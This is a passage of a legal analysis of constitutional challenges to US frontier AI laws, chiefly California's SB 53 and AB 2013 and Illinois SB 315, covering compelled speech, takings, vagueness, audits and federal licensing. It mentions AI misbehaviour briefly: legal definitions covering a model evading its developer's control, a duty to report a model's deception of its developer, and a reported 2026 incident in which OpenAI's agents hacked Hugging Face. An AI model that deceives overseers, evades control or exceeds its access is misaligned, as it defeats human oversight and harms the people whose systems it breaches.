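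A win for xAI on its speech claim against AB 2013 would hurt California's defense of SB 53 more than a loss for xAI would help it. A ruling for California would protect requirements to disclose facts about a product, but it would offer little support for requiring safety frameworks, because AB 2013 covers a company's past actions rather than the risks it foresees. If xAI won, even a list of datasets would be hard to require, and most of SB 53's publication duties would be at serious risk of being struck down.

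### Where SB 53's duties fall

*Sanchez* suggests asking whether each SB 53 duty calls for facts or opinions, whether those facts or opinions concern the developer's own operations, and whether they matter to customers or investors. A single document can contain several kinds of statement.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who receives it | Closest comparison | Prospects under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
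| Basic facts in the transparency report, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The public | Training-data summaries; a company's own emissions | Probably valid |
| Risk-assessment summaries in a large developer's transparency report | The public | Between emissions figures and climate-risk reports | Uncertain: test results are safer than conclusions about risk |
| Safety framework: procedures the developer follows | The public | A company's own emissions; posted terms of service | Probably valid if a court treats them as facts |
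| Safety framework: thresholds and judgments about catastrophic risk | The public | Climate-risk reports; content-moderation reports | Serious risk of strict scrutiny |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state | Climate-risk reports | Serious risk of strict scrutiny, though confidentiality helps |
| Critical safety incident reports | The state | Reports of workplace accidents | Probably valid for events; weaker for judgments about risk |

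The developers' argument begins with the legislature's definition of "catastrophic risk", which uses the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion and lists the ways a disaster might happen. A large developer must explain how it decides whether its models could cause such an event. No AI model has killed 50 people in one incident, so the answer is a forecast, and people in the industry disagree about whether the danger is serious or even real. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated must still publish a document organised around it. On this view, SB 53 combines the faults of SB 261 and AB 587 because it requires companies to make predictions and to express them in the legislature's terms.

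The Ninth Circuit's objection to SB 261 weakens an argument California could make, that a developer may write in its framework that it considers the risk negligible. SB 261 also let companies reach their own conclusions about climate risk, but the court objected to requiring them to address the question at all.

A better answer is that a framework mostly describes conduct. SB 53 requires a large developer to adopt safety procedures and follow them, and a company can report as fact that it tests each model for help with biological weapons and delays release above a certain score. SB 261 required only discussion and did not regulate emissions, and the court told California to consider regulating the underlying activity instead. SB 53 does regulate the underlying activity, at least lightly, and outsiders can learn from the published framework what the developer has undertaken to do. Developers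 will reply that part of the required conduct is forming an opinion, since someone has to decide which score is dangerous.

If a court accepts California's description, it still has to connect the framework to a transaction. A hospital that buys access to Claude may want to know how Anthropic protects the model from theft, and an investor may want to know whether a lawsuit could ruin the company. Both can use a framework much as investors use emissions figures. The connection is weakest for the summaries of risk from internal use, which concern models that a company uses itself, perhaps to write code or conduct research, and may never sell. Customers have little to compare, and they do not receive the summaries.

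The summaries and incident reports go only to the state, which will matter, but it is unclear how much. Businesses routinely file tax returns and accident reports without raising a free-speech issue, and a confidential filing does not make a company appear to the public to hold the state's views. But the children's impact assessments were also confidential, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to them, so California cannot safely assume that confidentiality takes a report outside the First Amendment. Incident reports are easier to defend mainly because most of them describe past events.

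The state and its supporters would prefer deferential review under *Zauderer*. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice asked for it for the climate-risk reports in an amicus brief in *Sanchez*, and the same argument could be made for AI. Companies have to disclose possible dangers in many settings. Drug makers list side effects that few patients will suffer, and companies that sell shares to the public describe risks that may never materialise. If every forecast were an opinion subject to strict scrutiny, much ordinary regulation would be at risk. The majority in *Sanchez* did not accept this argument for climate change, but it relied partly on the political dispute over climate policy. California could argue that preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon is not politically contested in the same way. Almost nobody opposes that aim, but people disagree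 about how likely the event is and what a company should do about it, which may be enough for a court to call the subject controversial.

Under intermediate scrutiny, California would need evidence that publication leads developers to act more safely or informs the people who deal with them. The emissions studies provided such evidence in *Sanchez*, but no comparable research exists for AI safety frameworks, which are only a few years old. The state could show how companies changed their practices after publishing a framework or after critics found gaps in one. A legislature should collect this evidence before it votes, because a court may be reluctant to accept reasons that lawyers supply later.

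Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over narrow tailoring. A developer could point out that several companies published frameworks before any law required it, and that California could instead ask for frameworks in confidence or set safety rules directly. California would have to explain what public criticism achieves that a regulator's confidential review would not. One reason is that outside researchers may have the expertise to notice a weak test that an emergency-services office would miss. But the court in *Sanchez* accepted voluntary disclosure as an alternative to a compulsory report, and it would probably be receptive to the developer's argument.

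SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. States may ban misleading commercial speech. If a court decides that statements about catastrophic risk are opinions on a public question, SB 53's prohibition also becomes harder to defend. Even then, a lie about whether a company ran a particular test would still be a false statement of fact.

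*Sanchez* does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, where earlier appellate rulings on compelled disclosure differ. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though the law was meant to protect the environment rather than prevent deception. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, applied strict scrutiny to an Illinois law that required shops to put a sticker marked "18" on sexually explicit video games. The court reasoned that deciding which games were sexually explicit was a matter of opinion, and that a shop might define the term differently from the state. It contrasted this with a statement about whether a product contains a particular chemical. Developers challenging SB 315 will argue that "catastrophic risk" is also a matter of opinion.

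### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

A disclosure duty that survives a First Amendment challenge may still be challenged as a taking of property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth applies that rule to the states. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". On this theory, a law that makes the company publish its datasets destroys the property.

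The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and federal law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to use it when evaluating competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether disclosure was a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the Court divided the answer by date:

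- Before October 1972 the statute promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and no claim.
- From then until the end of September 1978 the statute did promise to protect data that the company marked as a trade secret. Disclosing such data, or using it for a competitor in breach of that promise, could be a taking.
- After that the statute told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could decide whether registration was worth the price, and a company that accepts such a bargain has lost nothing that it had a right to keep.

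The last part favours California, because a developer that releases a model today knows what SB 53 and AB 2013 require. But the Supreme Court limited the argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a federal programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops. It said that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. California would argue that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins. That argument fits SB 53, which requires disclosures about dangers, better than AB 2013, which requires disclosures about training data whether or not the model is dangerous.

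xAI can draw on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. The judges did not agree on a single rationale, but a majority found a taking even though tobacco is plainly dangerous. Oregon's drug-price law offers California a more recent and closer precedent. It lets the state publish information that manufacturers claim as trade secrets when the public interest requires, and in *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit rejected a facial takings challenge to it along with the speech claim. The drug makers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, as PhRMA's *Petition Appendix* (2026) shows.

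Because AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, xAI has a better argument about expectations for those older models than it would have for new ones. The governor signed the law in September 2024, so a company that had already trained a model could not have taken the duty into account. Under *Monsanto*, however, surprise alone may not be enough. Monsanto had no claim for its oldest data because nobody had promised to keep it secret. But Monsanto had given that data to the agency itself, while AB 2013 would make xAI publish information that it still holds. xAI also has to identify a secret that a high-level summary would reveal. The name of an unusual private source might help a competitor, but a statement such as "We used text from public websites collected between 2021 and 2023" is unlikely to help much.

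Even a good takings claim rarely stops a law, because the Constitution forbids taking property without paying for it and the usual remedy is therefore money. In *Monsanto* the Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterwards, and in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) it repeated that courts should not normally forbid a taking when such a suit is available. The First Circuit's cigarette ruling shows that judges sometimes forbid one anyway, and a developer would argue that nobody can calculate a secret's value after every rival has read it. The speech claim is still a better basis for a preliminary injunction than the takings claim.

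SB 53 is much less exposed to takings claims than AB 2013 because developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. A developer that does so must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. The option to redact would make it difficult to argue that publication necessarily destroys valuable property. A dispute is more likely to arise later, if the Attorney General claims that a company has redacted too much, and the court would then rule on particular passages.

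## Evaluation and audit duties: compelled judgments, vague standards and inspections

An evaluation law can require a company to do up to four things: run a test, form a judgment about the result, act on that judgment, and let an outsider check its work. As an example of the last, a developer may redact trade secrets in the documents it publishes, but from 2028 Illinois will require it to show an auditor the full versions.

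A duty to test a model, for example by scoring its answers to virology questions, is ordinary regulation of conduct, much like a duty to crash-test cars. A developer might object that the Supreme Court has called the creation of information speech, but on that theory most product testing would be speech too. If the law also makes the developer write down whether the score means the model could help someone release a pathogen, the developer can bring a compelled-speech claim. If it must then reduce the risk, it can argue that the law is vague about how much risk is too much. If it must let an outside firm read its test logs, it can object that this is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment and that the state has handed public power to a private firm.

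### The 2024 ruling on children's risk assessments

California's children's act required a business to write an impact assessment before it offered a new online service that children were likely to use. The assessment had to address eight matters, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and whether its algorithms could harm them. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before any child used the service.

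In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that this duty probably violated the First Amendment, for two reasons. One was that it forced companies to give opinions. California argued that a business could estimate how much harmful material children would see without saying what counts as harmful. The court disagreed, citing the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more about them because the service profiles its users. The business cannot call that a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders is bad for children.

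The other reason was that the duty to reduce the risk turned companies into censors for the state, since the obvious way to reduce it was to hide lawful material. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California lost because it had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, teaching parents to use them, or relying on existing criminal laws.

California had also argued that the report was incidental to regulating how companies handle data. The court replied that the main effect of this provision was to compel speech, and that a state cannot protect such a provision by placing it in the same act as rules about conduct.

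### From harmful content to dangerous capabilities

The same opinion contains the best argument for frontier AI laws. The Ninth Circuit wrote that making businesses measure and disclose some kinds of risk "might not create a problem". It objected to the particular risk these businesses had to assess, that children would see speech the state disliked. It contrasted the assessments with a California privacy rule under which businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers must count the requests they receive to delete or correct that data. It also left open whether a shorter assessment, covering only the collection of sensitive data or features that prolong use, would be valid.

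An assessment of cyber risk looks more like the permitted kind, because whether a model can break into a hospital's network does not depend on anyone's view of what people should read. Two laboratories that run the same test should get similar scores. People also agree that mass death is a harm, but not on whether a frank article about suicide harms a teenager.

Weapons risk is harder to separate from speech because the dangerous help may be text, such as an explanation of how to grow a pathogen, and the usual safeguard is to make the model refuse. A developer could argue that the state is again making a company suppress speech. The state has a reasonable reply, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere, so a developer need not judge what is already in libraries. SB 315 also prohibits no particular answer.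 Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, and a court might not need to if the state can show that the assessment concerns only help with a weapon.

The 2024 ruling therefore applies only weakly to cyberattacks and loss of control, and somewhat more strongly to weapons. *Sanchez* is the greater danger for the state because the court there objected to compelled forecasts whether or not they concerned harmful content.

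A federal rule required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from mines that financed war in the Congo region. Some companies then had to declare that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down the compelled declaration but left the duty to investigate in force.

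SB 315 also differs from the children's act in what a company must do after making the judgment. A large developer must follow its own framework, which it can change if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois law does not require developers to eliminate any risk.

The children's act similarly requires businesses to enforce their own published terms and community standards. The trial judge first blocked this requirement because she thought it regulated content moderation, and she blocked it again after the 2024 appeal. California did not challenge that part of her second order. A developer could cite this, though a policy on securing model weights has much less to do with speech than a policy on hate speech.

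### How vague is "catastrophic risk"?

In its 2026 ruling on the children's act, the Ninth Circuit kept five prohibitions blocked for vagueness. One forbade a business to use a child's personal information in a way that it knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being". Others made exceptions for practices in the "best interests of children". California offered clear examples of detriment, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser. The court thought these examples too easy and asked whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would also count. Harm to a single child was enough for liability, so a company with millions of young users could break the law whenever one of them reacted badly.

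California took the meaning of "best interests" from custody cases, where a judge studies the life of one child, but a company would have to decide in advance for all children. The words "has reason to know" did not make the standard clearer either, because a company may know everything about how its product works and still be unable to tell whether the effect counts as material detriment.

Developers will point out that "material" and "materially" also appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California and New York use the same definition, and the Illinois wording follows it closely.

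| Phrase in the definition | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Mere speculation does not count | How likely the event must be |
| "materially contribute" | The model need not be the only cause | How much of the harm must be due to the model |
| "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage | How serious the harm must be | Little, except how to value lost data |
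| "single incident" | Many small, unrelated harms do not add up | Whether a month of linked cyberattacks is one incident |
| "expert-level assistance" | Basic help with a weapon is not enough | Which expert is the standard |
| "no meaningful human oversight" | A closely supervised model falls outside the crime and cyberattack category | Whether a person who approves every step without reading it counts |
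| "evading the control" | Loss of control is a separate category | Whether ignoring one instruction is evasion |

The Illinois text requires both the harm and the conduct, so a model that escapes its developer's control poses no catastrophic risk unless it could also cause deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct side by side, as though any of them were enough. The Forum also notes that an earlier version of New York's bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. "Foreseeable and material" is a looser test, because a small chance of a very large disaster may be material without being probable.

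Akerman lists most of the same open terms but still expects a vagueness challenge to fail, partly because courts are more lenient with civil regulation than with criminal law. That is generally true, but the children's act also carried only civil penalties. The numerical thresholds are a better defence, because whether a scenario would kill more than 50 people is a more definite question than whether something would hurt someone's feelings.

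The state's best answer is that SB 315 does not penalise anyone for creating a catastrophic risk. Its main fines are for failing to publish or send a required document, making misleading statements, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, and departing from the company's own framework. A developer that wrote its own threshold can hardly claim it had no notice of that threshold. A rule such as the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" of mitigation would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

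One reporting duty in SB 315 depends directly on vague wording. A company must report a model's deception of its developer if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Before the 72-hour deadline, the company must judge whether a risk that nobody has quantified has materially increased. Illinois would argue that a company in doubt can simply report, since the report is short and confidential. A careful challenger would probably attack only this part of the definition.

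### Inspections and the chance to object

Under the Fourth Amendment, searching a home or business premises without a judge's prior approval is normally unreasonable. The Supreme Court relaxes this rule for inspections that check compliance with a regulation. The government may conduct these inspections without a warrant, but the business must have a chance to raise its objections with a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing.

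Writing for five justices in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, Sotomayor (2015) applied this rule to hotels. Los Angeles required them to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held the inspection requirement invalid on its face but did not question the duty to keep the records.

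The remedy was easy to provide because an officer can issue a subpoena, often a simple form, without any evidence of a violation. An owner who objects can ask an administrative judge to cancel it. The city worried that owners would use the delay to falsify their records. Sotomayor answered that the police could guard the records in the meantime or get a warrant without warning the owner.

A looser rule applies to "closely regulated" industries, but in 45 years the Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in those industries, the government needs a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion about whom to search and when. A state could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as some of these industries, but it would have trouble showing a history of close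 oversight, since the first frontier AI law took effect in 2026. A legislature that wants officials to inspect test logs should therefore provide for subpoenas and a hearing.

Illinois relies on a private auditor instead of an official, so a court would first ask whether the Fourth Amendment applies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways under federal rules, including tests that the rules allowed but did not require. Illinois requires its audit, which strengthens the developer's argument that the Amendment applies. The state would reply that the developer chooses the auditor and largely controls the visit. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies. The copy that the developer must send to the state is redacted.

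If the amendment does apply, Illinois law partly provides the required chance to object. Only the Attorney General can seek the main fines, and only by suing, so a judge would hear the developer before it paid anything. But the law provides no way to settle a dispute over which materials are "reasonably necessary" for the audit. A developer may have to refuse a request before it can learn whether refusing exposes it to a fine of up to $1 million. A clause letting the developer take the dispute to a judge, with no fine while the case is pending, would remove most of this constitutional objection.

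### What the Illinois auditor decides

Akerman describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the enacted text limits it to section 10. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The audit does not cover incident reports to the state, whistleblower protection or the disclosure statement, which are in other sections.

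Most of the audit compares what a company promised with what it did. Checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements requires more judgment. If a developer has announced that its model poses little danger, the auditor must form some view of the danger to decide whether the announcement was misleading. The review of internal controls also requires judgment, because it covers whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

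SB 315 requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of professional rules. AI safety auditing has no equivalent, and SB 315 gives the state agency no express power to write one. According to Akerman, the trade group TechNet objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted Illinois to study the matter first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, and the enacted law requires no audits.

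The vagueness claim is stronger here than against "catastrophic risk". A developer might hire a firm in good faith and then hear from the Attorney General that the firm lacked "demonstrated competence". Illinois can answer that accounting rules on independence and evidence suit any audit, that the statute lists what the report must contain, and that the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation. The claim may also weaken if professional bodies publish standards before 2028.

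The delegation objection starts from cases in which private parties controlled what others could do. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours veto a home for elderly poor people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) it rejected a federal law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors. These decisions rest at least partly on due process, which also binds the states. A challenger could add a claim under the Illinois constitution.

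An Illinois auditor cannot fine a developer, stop a release or write a rule for the industry, and it is barred from having a financial interest in the company it audits. If it reports a violation, the Attorney General must still decide whether to sue and then prove the case in court. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in a telephone subsidy fund because the company gave advice and a federal agency made the decisions.

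Illinois should be careful with that precedent, because the more it says that officials supervise the auditor, the easier it becomes to call the auditor's visit a government search. Its better argument is that an auditor who can only report has no public power for officials to supervise. Congress would have more difficulty defending the FRONTIER Act, since private organisations would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Much would depend on the consequences of failing that assessment.

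Before publishing the audit report, the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it may not remove a criticism just because it disagrees. The developer can object that the state is making it publish someone else's opinion of its work. Illinois would answer that the company chose the auditor and is free to post a rebuttal beside the report, and that investors have long read auditors' opinions in company accounts. That answer is convincing for a finding that the developer skipped a promised test, but weaker for the auditor's recommendations, which Illinois could leave out of the public copy without losing much.

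## Licensing: agency authority, prior restraint and fair procedure

Unlike an Illinois auditor, a licensing agency could keep a model off the market. Suppose the U.S. Commerce Department adopted a rule barring companies from releasing a frontier model without the department's approval. A developer would object that Congress never gave the department this power, that the rule makes a company ask permission to speak, and that the procedure for refusing or withdrawing approval is unfair. A court would normally start with the first objection, because judges avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on statutory grounds.

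*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a licence of this kind would probably survive a legal challenge if Congress clearly authorised it and the agency followed fair procedures. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the paper openly favours restricting dangerous models. Its advice on agency authority is mostly sound, but it understates the difficulty of the free-speech problem.

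### Stretching an old statute

Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not say whether herring boats had to pay for them. The Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, and that they may learn from the agency's reasoning but need not accept it.

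*Loper Bright* does not require a licensing power to be "explicit and unambiguous", though Mark and Scher infer that it must be. The best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" standards. A court then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

The demand for explicit words comes from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for certain powers of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to use its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court thought those words too vague to support restructuring the energy market. The Regulatory Review's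 *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) adds that the doctrine may apply especially strongly when an agency extends its power in a new direction, as it would by requiring AI licences for the first time.

The Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on all trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a President "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. Those three gave weight to the fact that no President had used the act for tariffs in half a century, and they refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result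 by ordinary statutory interpretation.

Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI licensing would undoubtedly trigger the major questions doctrine, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. That conclusion now looks premature, because a majority of the justices think that significance alone does not trigger the doctrine, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. A developer challenging a licensing requirement would still be in a strong position, because no federal agency has ever licensed general-purpose AI models. The three dissenters in the tariff case also accept the doctrine for domestic policy, so six justices would apply some version of it. The other three would still look for the licensing power in the text of the statute.

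An administration that wants to act quickly might try to license AI under the Defense Production Act. President Biden's 2023 order used the act to require reports from AI developers, but President Trump revoked the order before anyone had challenged it in court. The act lets a President put government orders ahead of private ones, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and collect information. Mark and Scher point out that these powers exist to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. They add that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can hardly be scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. The power to collect information supports a reporting duty much better than a licensing requirement.

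IEEPA is a more interesting candidate because it mentions licences and lets a President prohibit exports and transactions in foreign-owned property. A licence requirement for giving a foreign company access to a model would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the tariffs had. But the act does not cover a release to American customers when no foreign country or national has an interest in the property. It also exempts "informational materials", and a developer posting its weights for anyone to download would invoke that exemption.

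The government has already reviewed models without a licensing statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, which Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary. That same month, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, which does not give the legal basis. Unlike a voluntary request, a forced suspension needs special authority, and in court the government would have had to name a statute that provided it.

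### What Congress can delegate

If Congress itself prohibited releasing a covered model without a licence, most of this dispute would disappear. The remaining arguments would be about the limits of the agency's power, such as whether it may lower the computing threshold or treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, and Congress can answer those questions in the statute.

The developer could then argue that Congress had given the agency too much power. Congress may not transfer its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let one make decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court last struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the telephone subsidy fund by six votes to three, although Congress had set no maximum for what companies must pay into it. The majority thought Congress had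 limited the Federal Communications Commission enough by telling it to raise a "sufficient" amount and describing the services that the fund should support.

A statute that says which models need a licence, which dangers the agency must assess and how much safety it should require would very probably pass this test. In 1943 the Court even accepted broadcast licences that depended on the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". But the dissenters in *Consumers' Research* wanted stricter limits, and the power to halt a product is greater than the power to set a fee. These delegation rules apply only to federal agencies. A state agency would be subject to its own state's delegation law, although the First Amendment and due process apply to federal and state agencies alike.

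Mark and Scher think an authorised agency's main difficulty would be speed. White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a significant rule and another 90 before it finalises one. Public comment usually adds 30 to 60 days, and approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200. They urge Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps. Congress could do that, but the agency would still have to explain its decisions. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. An agency that revised its safety tests every few months without hearing from anyone would have little in its records to support the changes.

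### Is a model speech?

The developer will call the licensing requirement a *prior restraint*, a law that makes people get official permission before they speak. Its argument is strongest for source code, the text that programmers write and read. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required him to get an arms export licence. A trial judge held in 1996 that the source code was speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, and held that the licensing scheme was an invalid prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again.

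The following year, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

Weights are a harder case. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*. But the holding concerned source code, so it is better to treat the question as open. The fact that people cannot read weights should not matter much, because they cannot read the numbers in a digital recording of a song either, and the song is still speech. A better reason to doubt that weights are speech is that nobody chose the individual numbers to express anything. The developer would answer that it chose how the model should behave, including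 which views it presents and which requests it refuses, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court protected social media companies' choices about what to display, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI tool would also be protected.

Mark and Scher think training code is probably protected, since engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it with one another. But a licence for releasing a finished model need not stop anyone from publishing that code, so the code matters less than it may seem.

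A developer can rely on its users' rights to defend a model's answers. Mark and Scher regard the output as the user's own speech, produced with a tool, and they doubt that the model has any rights. Readers can separately claim a right to receive the output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though the foreign governments behind it had no rights to assert. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a Florida judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it.

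### The reply that a licence regulates what a model does

Even if models are speech, the government can argue that it is regulating a dangerous function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order that barred a website from posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had targeted what the program did. A year earlier, the same court had denied protection to software that told customers when to trade currencies, because the seller expected them to follow the signals mechanically. The Supreme Court used related reasoning in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the sale of TikTok's American business, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because the concern about Chinese data collection was unrelated to what users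 said.

This reply works well for hacking and loss of control, because breaking into a company's computers is conduct, whatever text the software produces along the way. Mark and Scher worried that courts would want evidence of AI's destructive potential, which AI had not yet demonstrated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the incident to several new bills.

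The reply is weaker for weapons, because the dangerous help may itself be text. Mark and Scher concede that a test for bioweapon instructions may depend on content and face strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent. *Holder* helps show that the government may act before a disaster. But the ban covered only speech coordinated with those groups, and the Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently. A company that releases a model to the public is not coordinating with anyone in particular, so the government would need another argument that requiring a licence for every frontier model is narrowly tailored.

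The level of scrutiny therefore depends largely on what the agency tests for. A licence based on a model's hacking ability would have a good chance of receiving only intermediate scrutiny. If the agency could also refuse a model for political bias or offensive answers, the argument that the licence regulates a function would fail.

### The safeguards in *Freedman*

If a court decides that a licence restrains speech, it will look for the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and a court convicted him although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure could force a cinema owner to sue for months for permission to show a film. The Court held that a censor must issue a licence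 or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must then prove that the film is unprotected, and the judge must decide promptly.

The agency also needs clear standards for refusing a licence. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city could refuse one whenever it thought decency or public convenience required. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would have a similar weakness if Congress made it the test for a licence. Officials would have to weigh the model's benefits, including what people learn from it. The phrase might be definite enough to satisfy *Consumers' Research* and still be too loose under *Shuttlesworth*. If it failed under *Shuttlesworth*, the licence requirement could not operate without a replacement standard, because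 the agency would have no lawful basis for granting or refusing a licence.

Mark and Scher treat the *Freedman* safeguards as the key to a valid licence, but good procedure does not entitle a state to refuse one. Maryland's censors could refuse only films that the state was already entitled to ban, such as obscene ones. An AI agency would also have to justify its reasons for refusing a model under whichever level of scrutiny applied. The paper's claim that a content-neutral scheme needs no safeguards is also wrong. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies, the Court did not require the city to start a lawsuit itself but still required standards that a judge could apply.

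An AI agency could probably take longer to decide than a film censor, who could watch a film in an afternoon. The statute should still set a deadline and treat a missed deadline as approval. New York's disclosure statement raises little difficulty on this point because officials may not reject a complete one.

An outright ban has no licensing procedure that could help it survive judicial review. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence AI", according to WLRN. If a court treated that as a ban on publication, it might require something like the proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country that Justice Potter Stewart would have required in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In that case, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

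### Hearings before and after a suspension

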